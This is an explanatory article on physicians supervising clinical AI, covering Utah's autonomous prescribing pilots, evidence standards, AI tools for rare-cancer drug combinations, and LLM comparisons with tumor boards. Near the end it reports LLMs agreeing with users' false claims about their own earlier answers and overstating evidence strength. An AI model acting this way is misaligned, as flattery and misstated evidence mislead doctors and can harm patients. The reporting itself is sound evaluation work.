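# Doctors as supervisors of AI: medical training and the human role in diagnosis and prescribing

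## What does it mean for a doctor to supervise an AI?

Artificial intelligence in medicine includes programs that read scans, answer doctors' questions, write up visits and, in a few places, renew or issue prescriptions. Many of the newer ones run on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. EY's *What does AI in healthcare mean for clinical judgement and expertise?* cites an American Medical Association figure that 72% of clinicians used AI in 2026, up from 38% in 2023. Supervision means that a doctor checks, approves, corrects or stops the clinical decisions of such a system, with the authority to do so and responsibility for the result. Senior doctors supervise juniors in the same way during medical training. Supervising an AI is different because it is often right and, on some questions, draws on more information than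 the doctor checking it.

In December 2025, Raja-Elie Abdulnour, a lung and intensive-care doctor at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, described an everyday example in the WBUR radio broadcast *What the next generation of doctors needs to know about AI*. His patient was on a ventilator with pneumonia and had tested positive for streptococcus, a common and dangerous cause. Doctors usually then narrow the antibiotics, which means dropping the drugs that kill many kinds of bacteria and keeping one that targets the germ they found. The team was ready to do this when Abdulnour realized that he had seen the same patient a few months earlier, with the same symptoms and the same positive test, and that treatment for streptococcus had not helped. Perhaps the test was picking up the old infection.

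Abdulnour was the most senior doctor in the unit that day and wanted another opinion, so he asked OpenEvidence, a tool that searches the medical literature and writes an answer with references. Its answer was that the result could indeed be a false positive, with sources explaining why. Abdulnour read every word, considered whether it made sense, looked at the references, and told the team to hold off, so they kept the broad antibiotics. The patient improved and came off the ventilator. According to the program's host, later testing showed that the answer had been right.

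This is one case, told by the doctor who handled it. The recovery alone would prove little, since broad antibiotics usually kill streptococcus too; the later testing is stronger evidence. But the division of labor is clear. Abdulnour doubted the test result because of a remembered patient. The host said such tests give false positives in 3% to 4% of patients. That rate alone would favor believing the result, and only the earlier admission gave a reason to think this patient might be an exception. OpenEvidence supplied a referenced answer to a narrow question, and Abdulnour had the training to check it.

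### The steps of clinical work

Doctors do several jobs in a case like this, and an AI may be good at one and useless at another. One job is to gather information from the symptoms, the examination, the records and memories of the last admission. Another is to use that information to make a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings. Here, the findings could have come from a new streptococcal infection, or from some other cause while an old infection confused the test. The ranking depends on more than likelihood. In *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, published by You Can Know Things, an emergency doctor explains that emergency physicians deliberately rank conditions that could kill the patient higher, even rare ones.

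The doctor then chooses tests and decides how far to trust the results. Next, the doctor chooses a treatment, such as broad or narrow antibiotics, and prescribes it through an order that a nurse or pharmacist carries out. During follow-up, the doctor watches whether the patient's breathing improves and changes the plan if it doesn't. Deciding on tests, treatment and monitoring is usually called management reasoning, and it differs from diagnosis in that several options may be reasonable at once.

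OpenEvidence influenced the treatment by contributing to the differential diagnosis. It only gave advice, so it would have had no effect on the patient if Abdulnour had closed the window.

### From advice to action

Other systems produce decisions that go into effect, and supervision then depends on when a human reviews them. A doctor is *in the loop* if they approve each decision before it takes effect. The review *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* describes one such system, PI-RADSAI, for prostate MRI scans. The radiologist sees the software's assessment and confirms, modifies or rejects it, using information about the patient that the software lacks.

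When a doctor is *on the loop*, the AI acts while the doctor monitors it and can intervene. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a conversational system that does routine outreach to patients. Clinicians don't sit in on every conversation, so staff review selected ones afterwards, and the system is supposed to hand over any that meet set criteria.

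An *autonomous* AI is one whose clinical decisions take effect without a human approving them. A system with a doctor on the loop is therefore already autonomous, and such systems differ in how much anyone checks afterwards. Nolla Health's acne app, which began a pilot in Utah in October 2026, is due to move from full advance review to occasional checks. The software scores acne from pictures of the face, picks one of eight creams and gels, and writes the prescription. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), physicians check every prescription in advance for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the app sends prescriptions straight to the pharmacy and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician spot-checks at least 10% once a month, so a doctor may never see up to 90% of them. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands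 AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that, to advance a phase, the software must match the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time and must not miss any patient it should have refused or referred to a doctor.

A doctor who is in the loop may also do little of the work. Doctronic, another company in Utah, runs a system that renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (April 2026) stated that a licensed physician still approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, a Doctronic executive agreed that doctors were in the loop but added that "the AI is still doing all the work."

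The table sets these and similar examples against the steps of clinical work. The Nolla entries on the right describe planned phases.

| Step | AI advises | AI acts once a human approves | AI acts without prior approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Summary of a patient's records | Draft note of a visit, made from the conversation (WBUR) | Checks on side effects and allergies before a renewal (Utah Department of Commerce) |
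| Differential diagnosis | OpenEvidence's answer about the false positive | Reading of a prostate MRI | Nolla's acne score |
| Choosing tests | Alert that a patient may be deteriorating (Poursoltan and colleagues) | – | – |
| Choosing treatment | Drug combinations for rare cancers | Exercise plans for pelvic floor problems, which a physical therapist reviews (Holland & Knight) | Nolla's choice of cream or gel |
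| Prescribing | – | Doctronic's renewals in the first phase | Nolla's prescriptions after the first 100 patients |
| Follow-up | – | Draft replies to patients' messages (Poursoltan and colleagues) | Routine outreach conversations |

Not every system ought to move up to the more automated levels in the table. Poursoltan and colleagues say explicitly that more automation is not always better, and that for many uses it may remain right to keep a human in the loop permanently.

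Official scales use the same words differently. The American Medical Association, in *CPT Appendix S*, a guide to the wording of billing codes revised in May 2026, has three levels of "autonomous" software. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment and a doctor must implement or reject it, so the doctor is in the loop. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* calls much the same behavior "advisory." At Level II, the action goes ahead unless somebody cancels it, and at Level III, the software starts the action itself and continues until a doctor intervenes. Only Levels II and III are autonomous in the sense used here. The difference between Levels I and II matters when a busy doctor does nothing, because the treatment waits at Level I but goes ahead at Level II.

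### How doctors supervise each other

A doctor in North America typically spends four years in medical school and then several more in residency, which is paid work in a hospital or clinic under senior doctors. Grover (2026), in *The AI agent-augmented physician*, calls this system essentially an apprenticeship. Students take histories, write notes, draw up differential diagnoses and propose care plans, under supervision that loosens as they improve.

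A resident examines the patient, reports the findings and proposes a plan. The senior doctor, or attending physician, asks for the reasoning, may also examine the patient, and then approves or changes the plan. *AI Interventions to Alleviate Healthcare Shortages and Enhance Work Conditions*, a study of intensive care, describes a hierarchy in which attending physicians must sign off the decisions that residents suggest. A more experienced resident may handle a night alone and go over the decisions with the attending in the morning. So residents, too, move from having a supervisor in the loop to having one on the loop as they show that they can be trusted.

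In its October 2026 framework, the American Medical Association proposed nearly the same rule for machines, that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance," as Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. The framework is not binding, but it is consistent with how Utah has staged its pilots.

Medical apprenticeship assumes that the supervisor knows more than the trainee. An attending has done the resident's job, has made or seen the usual mistakes, and can question the resident to find the weak point in their reasoning. An LLM is harder to question. In *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025) note that LLMs generate probabilistic responses and reveal little of the reasoning behind them, which makes it hard to judge how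 reliable a given answer is. They cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong LLM answers to clinical scenarios.

The assumption may also be false for AI, since some systems now outscore doctors on tests of diagnosis. A viewpoint in the medical journal *JAMA*, quoted in TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, argues that AI alone is likely to do better than a doctor working with AI in the cognitive parts of medicine. That is a forecast, and two of its authors have a stake in the matter, since Neal Khosla heads the health company Curai Health and Vinod Khosla founded the investment firm Khosla Ventures. A smaller reversal is already under way in teaching hospitals, where many learners will have more experience with AI than their teachers, according to UCSF's *Latest Publications on AI in Medical Education*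 (2025).

A supervisor who knows less than the AI can still be useful, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. OpenEvidence could search more papers on false positives than Abdulnour could have read that day, but he still supervised it well. To do that, he needed something to check the answer against and the skill to check it. Doctors have much less to check against when no trial has tested a drug combination. They also need to keep practicing to maintain the skill.

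### What counts as evidence

Researchers can test how well the AI performs and whether supervision works, but their tests support very different conclusions. Many use vignettes, which are written cases, real or invented, that doctors and AI systems work through on equal terms. Vignettes are cheap and repeatable, and they let researchers include rare diseases or plant errors on purpose. Their weakness is that someone has already done the first step of clinical work, finding the relevant facts. With Abdulnour's patient, most of the achievement on the ward was noticing the earlier admission. A vignette of the case would either mention that admission, giving readers a heavy hint, or omit it, leaving them no way to discover it.

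Studies of real patients avoid that problem to varying degrees. Marks, writing for the University of California, describes one that combined an AI with a biological marker of lung infection. The researchers used data from 98 critically ill patients they had recruited before the COVID-19 pandemic and 59 from during it, and compared the results with the diagnoses of the doctors who had admitted those patients to intensive care. The AI and the marker were each correct about 80% of the time on their own. Comparing diagnoses measures accuracy but cannot show whether anyone recovered sooner because of the AI. What Poursoltan and colleagues call silent deployment, where a hospital runs a system on its current patients and logs the output without showing it to the staff, has the same limitation.

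To learn whether an AI helps, researchers have to let it influence care and compare the results with care given without it, ideally by assigning patients at random. Tracking only the system's accuracy after launch can mislead. If an alert correctly marks a patient as likely to deteriorate and staff prevent it, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records. The software therefore appears less accurate as staff get better at responding to its alerts.

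It also matters whether a study uses process measures, which record whether staff delivered care as recommended, or patient outcomes, which record what happened to the patient's health. ContagionLive (2026) reported that about 65% of antibiotic decisions were in line with the results of a pneumonia panel, a test that looks for many germs at once. A measure like that would probably count Abdulnour's decision to keep broad antibiotics after a positive result as a mismatch, although the patient came off the ventilator.

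Doctronic's early figures are process measures too. Fierce Healthcare reports that over the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing physicians agreed with those recommendations 91% of the time. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, because most outcome measures were due only in later phases.

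Using agreement as a measure also assumes that the supervisor is right. A doctor who changes nothing may have found nothing wrong or may have barely looked. When the doctor and the AI disagree, the doctor may be wrong. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study of AI systems extracting quality measures from hospital records in which human mistakes accounted for nearly half of the discrepancies.

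## How does an AI choose a drug combination for a rare cancer?

For a common cancer, a doctor can usually start from a guideline based on trials that randomly assigned patients to treatments. Rare cancers often have no such trials because there are too few patients. Researchers in Europe usually call a cancer rare if fewer than 6 people in 100,000 develop it each year, and some types have only a few dozen new cases a year in a whole country. Without trials, doctors rely on case reports, each about one or a few patients, scattered across decades of journals. These reports overrepresent successes, a problem called publication bias, because a doctor is more likely to write up a patient who recovered on an unusual drug than one who didn't.

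Genetic tests give doctors more information, but they also divide patients into smaller groups. Two people with the same rare cancer may have different mutations, and a drug that blocks the product of one mutation may do nothing against another. Many tumors carry several mutations, so blocking one can leave the others driving growth. This is the main argument for combining drugs and the idea behind I-PREDICT, a trial that matched combinations to each patient's tumor.

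The number of possible combinations grows very fast as drugs are added. If a doctor can choose from 300 cancer drugs, there are 300 × 299 ÷ 2 = 44,850 possible pairs, since the order doesn't matter, and 300 × 299 × 298 ÷ 6 = 4,455,100 combinations of three. If each drug had three possible doses, there would be about 404,000 versions of the pairs and 120 million of the triples. Suppose 1,000 people a year develop some cancer and all of them join a trial with 50 patients per combination. Researchers could test 20 pairs a year, and would need more than 2,200 years to test them all at one dose level per drug.

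An AI can narrow the list using published research on the drugs, the genes and better-studied cancers, but it cannot get around this shortage of patients. Much of this work is drug repurposing, which means using an existing drug for a disease it wasn't developed to treat. Doctors already do this when they prescribe off-label, for uses the regulator has not approved. Pesheva, in *Researchers Harness AI to Repurpose Existing Drugs for Treatment of Rare Diseases*, reports that nearly 30% of drugs approved in the United States have gained at least one further approved use, often through luck or a doctor's hunch.

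### Scoring links in a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph is a database of drugs, genes, diseases and other entities, and the relations between them. If one paper reports that drug X blocks protein Y, and another that protein Y is overactive in disease Z, a program can follow the links and suggest drug X for disease Z, even if nobody has written about the two together. *From Literature to Hypotheses* (Younis, Basak and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Don Swanson, who in 1988 published a paper on eleven neglected connections between migraine and magnesium.

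Every Cure, a nonprofit that the University of Pennsylvania immunologist David Fajgenbaum co-founded in 2022, compares about 4,000 drugs with about 18,500 diseases and scores each of the 74 million pairs from 0 to 0.99. A higher score means that the drug and the disease have more data in common, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Penn used an AI tool matched a patient’s rare disease*. One match paired Castleman disease, a rare lymph node disorder that can cause organ failure, with TNF inhibitors, which doctors prescribe for rheumatoid arthritis. These drugs act on some of the genes that the disease affects. Fajgenbaum said people knew about both effects but had not connected them. The match scored 0.83, close to the 0.87 and 0.89 of known Castleman treatments, and one patient went into remission on a TNF inhibitor.

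A score of 0.83 ranks the pair against other pairs by how strongly the data connect them. It does not mean that the drug has an 83% chance of working. Even a very good ranking leaves a lot of work for people, because if just one in 10,000 of the 74 million pairs were a worthless match with a high score, there would be 7,400 to rule out. Fajgenbaum's team was considering four matches for its first recommendations.

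Each score also covers only one drug, so a doctor who combines the two highest-scoring drugs for a disease can't tell from the scores how they will affect each other. Two drugs that act on a disease through the same genes may both score well but add little benefit when combined, or they may share a side effect that makes the combination intolerable.

Harvard Medical School's TxGNN covers a similar range. GNN stands for graph neural network, a program that represents each drug and disease as a list of numbers and adjusts those numbers to reflect its connections. Diseases that involve similar genes end up with similar numbers, so a drug for a well-understood disease can become a candidate for a similar but poorly understood one. Pesheva reports that TxGNN drew on nearly 8,000 medicines, some still experimental, and found candidates for 17,080 diseases. On average, it was nearly 50% better than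 the leading alternative models at identifying candidates and 35% more accurate at predicting contraindications, which are reasons not to give a drug to a particular patient. These gains are relative to other models, so TxGNN could still be wrong most of the time.

TxGNN's developers also asked it for drugs for three rare conditions that were absent from its training data. The suggestions fit what doctors know about how the drugs work. This is an encouraging but weak test, because many drugs that fit the known biology fail in trials. TxGNN displays a rationale for each suggestion that a doctor can check. The developers say dose and timing would still need separate evaluation.

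Errors can enter a knowledge graph when a program turns sentences into relations. In *From Mutation to Medication*, Ashrafi and Daneshjou (2026) give an example from a curated cancer database. The entry for olaparib, a drug for cancers with a mutated BRCA1 gene, includes a warning that *secondary* mutations in BRCA1 may make a tumor resistant. If the program drops the word "secondary," the graph records that olaparib fails in patients with BRCA1 mutations, the same patients doctors give it to. When Ashrafi and Daneshjou removed entries with conditions like this one, along with entries that named a gene but no specific mutation, only 20 of the database's 88 resistance cases remained.

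Correct relations can mislead too. A drug and a disease may involve the same gene, but this is only an association. The drug helps if it changes the gene's activity in the right direction, strongly enough and in the right cells. A missing link between a drug and a cancer is ambiguous. It may mean that nobody has tried the drug, or that someone tried it, saw no benefit and never published the result. Researchers also write far more about some genes than others, so paths through those genes are easier to find.

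Trial registries offer a partial remedy, because researchers register trials whether or not they later succeed. *Bridging Data Gaps in Oncology* describes a system that used an LLM to extract more than 100,000 cancer trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, covering 78 cancer types and 5,315 treatments. The researchers scored each trial partly on its outcomes. They then used collaborative filtering to suggest treatments that scored well in similar cancers, much as a shop recommends products that similar customers liked. The paper reports that experts judged some of the suggestions for melanoma clinically meaningful. Melanoma has many trials, however, and if a rare cancer has only two or three, the method has little basis for identifying similar cancers.

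### LLMs that predict or propose combinations

LLMs can work directly from text, without the graph. Li and colleagues (2024) built an LLM called CancerGPT to predict whether two drugs are synergistic, meaning that their combined effect is greater than expected from their separate effects. The data came from cell lines, which are cancer cells that laboratories keep growing in dishes. Some tissues have many results and others very few. Li and colleagues turned each result into a sentence naming the drugs and the cells, so that the model could also use whatever its earlier training text contained about them.

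Researchers tested CancerGPT on seven tissues, giving it few or no examples from the tissue in question, and still reported significant accuracy. The model has about 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and did about as well as a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion. The tissues were called rare because the data included few examples from them, but they included pancreas, liver and stomach, where cancer is common. The model also predicts how cells in a dish respond, so its predictions don't account for how the liver breaks the drugs down or whether they damage the heart or bone marrow.

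CancerGPT needs someone to supply the drug pair. In 2025, a team led by the University of Cambridge reported using GPT-4, a general-purpose LLM, to propose the pairs itself. The researchers asked for combinations that would attack a common laboratory line of breast cancer cells and spare healthy cells. They told GPT-4 to avoid standard cancer drugs and to prefer cheap drugs that were already approved. They then tested the suggested drugs on the cells, both alone and in combination.

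Three of the first 12 pairs worked better than current breast cancer drugs, according to the university. The researchers gave GPT-4 these results and asked again, and three of its next four pairs also looked promising. One standout pair combined simvastatin, which lowers cholesterol, with disulfiram, which doctors prescribe for alcohol dependence.

The success rate rose from 25% to 75% after GPT-4 received feedback, but with only 16 pairs tested, the rise could be due to chance. If the six successes had fallen at random among the 16 pairs, the last four would have included at least three of them about 12% of the time. A fairer test would have compared GPT-4's pairs with pairs chosen by a pharmacologist or drawn at random from the same cheap, approved drugs. The team said that hallucinations, the false statements that LLMs sometimes produce, could be useful here by leading to unusual ideas.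 That makes sense in a laboratory, where a bad idea wastes only some cells and a little time, but not in a clinic, where it could harm a patient.

CoDHy, which Younis and colleagues built and call an AI co-scientist, combines an LLM with a knowledge graph. The user enters a cancer and a biomarker, usually a mutated gene, and chooses how many abstracts to fetch from PubMed, the main index of medical papers. The software extracts relations from those abstracts and merges them with others from twelve databases of genes, drugs, side effects and trials. It then takes many random walks through the graph, stepping from entity to entity, and assigns similar numbers to entities that appear in similar parts of the walks. An LLM receives the facts directly connected to the biomarker, plus the entities most similar to it, and proposes drug pairs. The same LLM then searches PubMed for each pair, gives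 it a safety score and recommends "proceed," "caution" or "reject."

Younis and colleagues acknowledge that the random walks don't account for the type of each relation, so a drug that activates a protein and a drug that blocks it can look alike at this step. This is a particularly bad form of the association problem.

Younis and colleagues tested CoDHy on seven pairings of a cancer and a biomarker, with four drug combinations for each. PubMed had no paper mentioning both drugs together for 36% of CoDHy's combinations, compared with 11% when they used the LLM without the graph. They count this as a gain in novelty. However, 64% of CoDHy's combinations had at least one supporting paper, compared with 93% for the LLM alone. The two measures are nearly opposites, since a drug pair counts as novel when PubMed has nothing on it. An unpublished pair may be a new idea or an old failure that nobody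 wrote up, and CoDHy cannot distinguish between the two.

Its safety scores don't help much either. In the two full sets of results that Younis and colleagues print, all eight pairs have a safety score of 8, including two that the system rejected and one for which it found no clinical study. All four pairs in one set also tie on the overall score, so their ranking is arbitrary. That set includes one pair with osimertinib and another with AZD9291, osimertinib's code name during development, so the software apparently treated one drug as two. Younis and colleagues report no laboratory tests of any of the pairs and say the LLM's verdicts cannot fully replace expert judgment.

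### A model of the tumor that doctors can read

In October 2026, researchers at University College London (UCL) published a very different kind of system, which they wrote by hand. Ralls's *Digital twins of cancer patients could help doctors find better treatments* describes how the team read 191 papers and drew a map of how one cancer works. The map has 142 nodes for genes, proteins and cell processes, joined by 379 arrows that each show one node switching another on or off. Each node can be off, low or fully on. Two final nodes show whether the cancer cells die and whether they keep multiplying.

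The cancer was triple-negative breast cancer, which makes up about 15% of breast cancers and is not rare. Its cells lack the three receptors that most breast cancer drugs target, so doctors have fewer drugs to choose from.

The team first adjusted the map until it reproduced 160 laboratory results from 33 other papers. Then they made a "digital twin" of each of 31 tumors from a completed trial called PARTNER, in which patients received chemotherapy before surgery, some of them with olaparib. They made each twin by fixing the map's nodes to match the tumor's mutations. For example, if a tumor had a disabled BRCA1 gene, they set its BRCA1 node to zero. They then gave each twin the treatment that the patient had received and simulated how the effects spread along the map's arrows.

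The twins matched the real result in 23 of 31 cases, or 74%. They were right about 10 of the 14 patients whose cancer disappeared completely and 13 of the 17 whose cancer didn't. Guessing "incomplete response" for every patient would have been right 17 times, six fewer than the twins. With only 31 tumors, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 86%.

To look for better treatments, the team took the 13 twins that had correctly shown resistance to treatment and switched off the genes in the map one at a time. For 12 of them, blocking at least one extra drug target pushed the simulated cells toward dying. For 10, the model predicted that the cancer would disappear, in eight cases with one added drug and in two with a pair. The most useful target was ATM, a protein that helps cells repair their DNA. The remaining tumor contained three distinct populations of cancer cells, and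 simulating them separately revealed targets for each that the combined model had missed.

These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the team dropped the eight twins whose predictions were wrong before the search, which a doctor can't do with a new patient. Going by the counts above, the model would have marked 17 of the 31 patients as resistant. Four of those 17 responded completely to the standard drugs, so they would have received an extra drug they didn't need. Another four patients had resistant tumors that the model marked as responsive, so they would not have received one.

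Unlike an LLM, the map lets a doctor follow the arrows from a mutation to a prediction and dispute any of them. Each arrow also represents an effect in a particular direction, marked "on" or "off," while a graph link may record only that two things occur together. But the arrows come from published papers, so they reflect publication bias, and the map leaves out immune cells and the tissue around the tumor. Switching off a node also simulates a drug that blocks its target completely and affects nothing else. Real drugs have doses and side effects, and the project's leader, Jasmin Fisher, said that a doctor might well reject a suggestion as too toxic.

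The team also found that among certain breast cancer patients in a public database, those with mutations in the 29 genes the model had picked out lived longer after chemotherapy. This association doesn't show that a drug targeting those genes would lengthen anyone's life. A rare cancer would pose an earlier problem, because there may not be 191 useful papers to read.

### LLMs against tumor boards

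Hospitals bring hard cancer cases to a tumor board, a meeting of specialists who agree on a recommendation for each patient. A *molecular* tumor board bases its recommendation on the genetic changes in the tumor. Researchers often test cancer software by comparing its answers with a board's recommendations.

Long before LLMs, doctors compared their treatment choices with those of IBM's Watson for Oncology. IBM developed the system in the 2010s with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. It ranked treatments for a patient and listed supporting papers. In 2018, doctors in Bengaluru reported that its options agreed with their tumor board's choice in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. That same year, the news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect recommendations. According to STAT, the system was trained on small numbers of invented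 cases instead of real patients' records, and its answers reflected the preferences of a few specialists. If so, agreement with another hospital mainly showed that the two hospitals practiced alike. IBM sold much of its health business to an investment firm in 2022, and researchers have since tested general-purpose LLMs in the same way.

In *Large language model processing capabilities of ChatGPT 4.0* (2025), Schmutz, Sommer and colleagues compared ChatGPT with a molecular tumor board on real cases. According to Ashrafi and Daneshjou's summary, ChatGPT suggested more treatments per case than the board did, with evidence of varying quality. John Snow Labs, which sells medical language models, reports that what appears to be the same study covered 20 cases, with a median of three proposals from ChatGPT and one from the board. A longer list is more likely to include something useful, but someone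 has to check every item on it. In an earlier test by Benary and colleagues, which Ashrafi and Daneshjou cite, board members preferred a human expert's work to that of four LLMs in 37 of 43 choices.

AI's results vary widely on the kind of decisions ordinary tumor boards make, which are mostly choices among surgery, radiation and drugs. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* describes a blinded study of 106 patients in Hyderabad in which ChatGPT agreed fully with the board on 54.7% of the main questions. In a liver cancer study that The ASCO Post reported, the best of three LLMs matched the treatment patients had received only 32.7% of the time.

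High agreement can also be misleading. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, a study of cancers of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts, found roughly 60% to 70% overall agreement with the board. But the board had chosen chemotherapy in 77 of its 107 decisions, so a program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have matched the board's type of treatment 72% of the time. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, one LLM agreed with the board on whether to aim for a cure in 16 of 17 patients, but the board had aimed for a cure in 15 of the 17. The LLM also pointed out a finding on one patient's scan that nobody had followed up, and the board added a follow-up examination to its recommendation.

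Giving an LLM tools seems to help. Ferber and colleagues (2025) connected GPT-4 to a cancer database, a literature search and software for reading images, and tested this agent on 20 realistic but invented cases. It reached correct conclusions 91% of the time and did far better than GPT-4 alone on the treatment plans. But it cited the relevant guidelines accurately only about 75% of the time, so a doctor using the citations to check its conclusions would often have been looking at the wrong evidence.

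When an LLM cites a real paper but overrates its evidence, the error is harder to catch than an invented paper, which a search would fail to find. Ashrafi and Daneshjou cite a benchmark in which GPT-4o and two other models systematically placed mutations in stronger categories of evidence than they belonged in. A doctor can look up the reference and confirm that it exists and mentions the right gene and drug, but has to read it to learn that it describes, for example, an experiment on mice.

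LLMs also have trouble with answers that lie between yes and no. In *OpenMTB-Audit*, Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked LLMs to judge the proposed treatment in each of 500 invented lung cancer cases. In 60 cases the drug suited the mutation, but the patient was very frail or had already been through a lot of treatment. The right label was "partially supported," which meant that an oncologist should review the plan. Eight setups of GPT-4o and its smaller version, both released in 2024, missed this label in 83% to 100% of the 60 cases. The most accurate setup called 31 of them supported and 29 unsupported. All eight approved an unsupported drug at most 2.2% of the time, so they looked safe by that measure. A simple program of fixed rules missed the "partially supported" label in only 6.7% of cases, though the same team had written both the rules and the cases.

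The most informative test uses drugs that should not work. Ashrafi and Daneshjou collected 1,464 cases from five databases in which a mutation makes a tumor resistant to a drug, and asked ten LLMs whether the drug was a reasonable choice. On the main set of 312 cases, the nine models in their main comparison endorsed the drug in 21.8% to 81.4% of cases. The worst, a small open model called Qwen 2.5 7B, also endorsed 82.3% of drugs that do work, so it endorsed most drugs whether or not they worked. Claude Opus 5, released in 2026, endorsed 23.7% of the drugs that should not work and 70.1% of those that do, and separated the two groups better than any other model.

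Many models stated that the mutation caused resistance to the drug and then recommended it anyway. When the researchers quoted that statement back to the model, it endorsed the drug in no more than 3.5% of cases. But when they falsely told the model that it had concluded the opposite, endorsements rose in all seven models tested this way, reaching 95.2% in GPT-4o. So if a doctor misremembers an LLM's earlier answer and repeats the mistake in a follow-up question, the LLM may well agree with it. Supplying the correct database entry cut strong recommendations of the wrong drug to between 0.3% and 3.5%.

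Some of the models' apparent errors may be errors in the databases. OncoKB, a cancer database that Memorial Sloan Kettering maintains, had an assessment of 175 of the 312 main cases and confirmed resistance in only 41. In those 41 cases, four of the models each endorsed the drug at most once.

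## Have patients benefited from AI-chosen drugs, and what can their doctors check?

A few very sick patients have recovered on drugs that an AI helped to choose. The best known is Joseph Coates, of Renton, Washington, who was 37 when he nearly died of POEMS syndrome. In this rare disorder, abnormal plasma cells (the blood cells that make antibodies) lead to damage in the nerves, heart, kidneys and other organs. Multiple myeloma, a much more common cancer, arises from the same type of cell.

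Morgan's New York Times article *Doctors told him he was going to die* (March 2025) describes Coates as barely conscious, with only the decision of whether to die at home or in the hospital left to make. *Clinician Recognition* (2025), from Valley Medical Center, which treated him, adds that his kidneys had failed, fluid had collected around his heart, and he needed drugs in intensive care to keep up his blood pressure.

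Coates's girlfriend contacted David Fajgenbaum, the co-founder of Every Cure, whom the couple knew from a rare disease meeting. Fajgenbaum sent a suggestion, and Coates's oncologist, Wayne Gao, gave him chemotherapy, immunotherapy and steroids. Within a week Coates no longer needed the blood pressure drugs. He became well enough for a stem cell transplant, which rebuilds the bone marrow after very strong chemotherapy, and he was still in remission in June 2025.

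### Who chose Coates's drugs?

The accounts disagree about what the AI did. Penn Medicine's *Doctors Told Him He Was Going to Die* says an AI model generated the whole combination. Valley Medical Center reports that the AI suggested a chemotherapy regimen and Gao added the immunotherapy and steroids because his patient was so ill. In *David Fajgenbaum TED Talk*, Fajgenbaum (2025) said "we" recommended three drugs that doctors commonly use for multiple myeloma. The Philadelphia Inquirer mentions a match with a single myeloma drug. Bio.News' *I am BIO Podcast* says the algorithms found treatments through POEMS' similarity to another disease, presumably myeloma.

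Penn has an interest in promoting its research and Valley in promoting its doctor, and neither account names the drugs or gives their scores. The AI probably did not choose the whole regimen. Each of Every Cure's scores covers only one drug, and Fajgenbaum told Radiolab (2025) that the organization was not building a tool that considers a patient's other conditions. If the system he used for Coates worked the same way, a person must have turned the ranking into a regimen for a man with failing kidneys. The accounts support the more limited claim that the AI helped point to myeloma drugs and doctors decided what to give.

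A doctor could also have reached myeloma drugs without AI. Cleveland Clinic's *Case report 51 year old with POEMS syndrome* describes drugs aimed at plasma cells as a treatment that may succeed, and a transplant of the patient's own stem cells as the best approach for patients who can have one. The drugs help fairly often. OncoDaily's *Myeloma Paper of the Day, July 3rd, suggested by Robert Orlowski* (2024) summarizes a trial in which a three-drug combination improved the blood disease in eight of ten newly diagnosed patients. Results were weaker in patients whose earlier treatment had failed, as Coates's had. OncoDaily's *Myeloma Paper of the Day, June 21st, suggested by Robert Orlowski* (2025) summarizes a series of about 13 such patients who received newer antibody drugs. Eight improved clinically, and half needed another treatment within 11 months.

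The transplant also makes it harder to judge how much the new drugs helped, because a transplant can bring a long remission by itself. But it can't explain Coates's improvement in the first week, when he came off the blood pressure drugs. The new drugs are the most likely reason for that improvement, and without it he would not have lived to have the transplant.

Gao had to decide while none of this was settled. An online forum thread, Jaybee00's *Doctors Told Him He Was Going to Die* (2025), quotes the New York Times article in which Gao called the combination "a little bit crazy." He worried that it might kill Coates faster. But Coates was young and had no other treatment left, so Gao went ahead.

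### The Castleman patient

The other well-known patient is the man with Castleman disease who went into remission on a TNF inhibitor. He had the idiopathic multicentric form, in which the immune system attacks the organs for no known reason. In *Chasing Every Cure*, Greco describes him as a Canadian surgeon who fell ill at 47 with stomach pain and fever. Over two years, his hematologist, Luke Chen, tried every drug known to work for the disease, but each helped for only a few months. Doctors were discussing palliative care when Chen called Fajgenbaum.

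Fajgenbaum had two reasons to suggest adalimumab (Humira), a TNF inhibitor. The AI had ranked it first among possible new treatments for the disease. Penn Medicine's *AI tool helps find life-saving medicine for rare disease* (2025) reports that his laboratory had also found high TNF signaling in the most severely ill patients, and that patients' immune cells made more TNF when activated than healthy people's cells did. In Huberman Lab's *Using Existing Drugs in New Ways to Treat & Cure Diseases*, Fajgenbaum said they tried the drug partly because of that laboratory work. Because the AI ranking and the laboratory findings both informed the choice, this patient's outcome doesn't show how reliable a high AI score is on its own.

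Chen had never considered a TNF inhibitor. He thought of them as fairly weak, and much stronger drugs had already failed. He agreed to try one without expecting much, and within a few weeks his patient was in remission. Two years later the man was still well, taking one injection a week.

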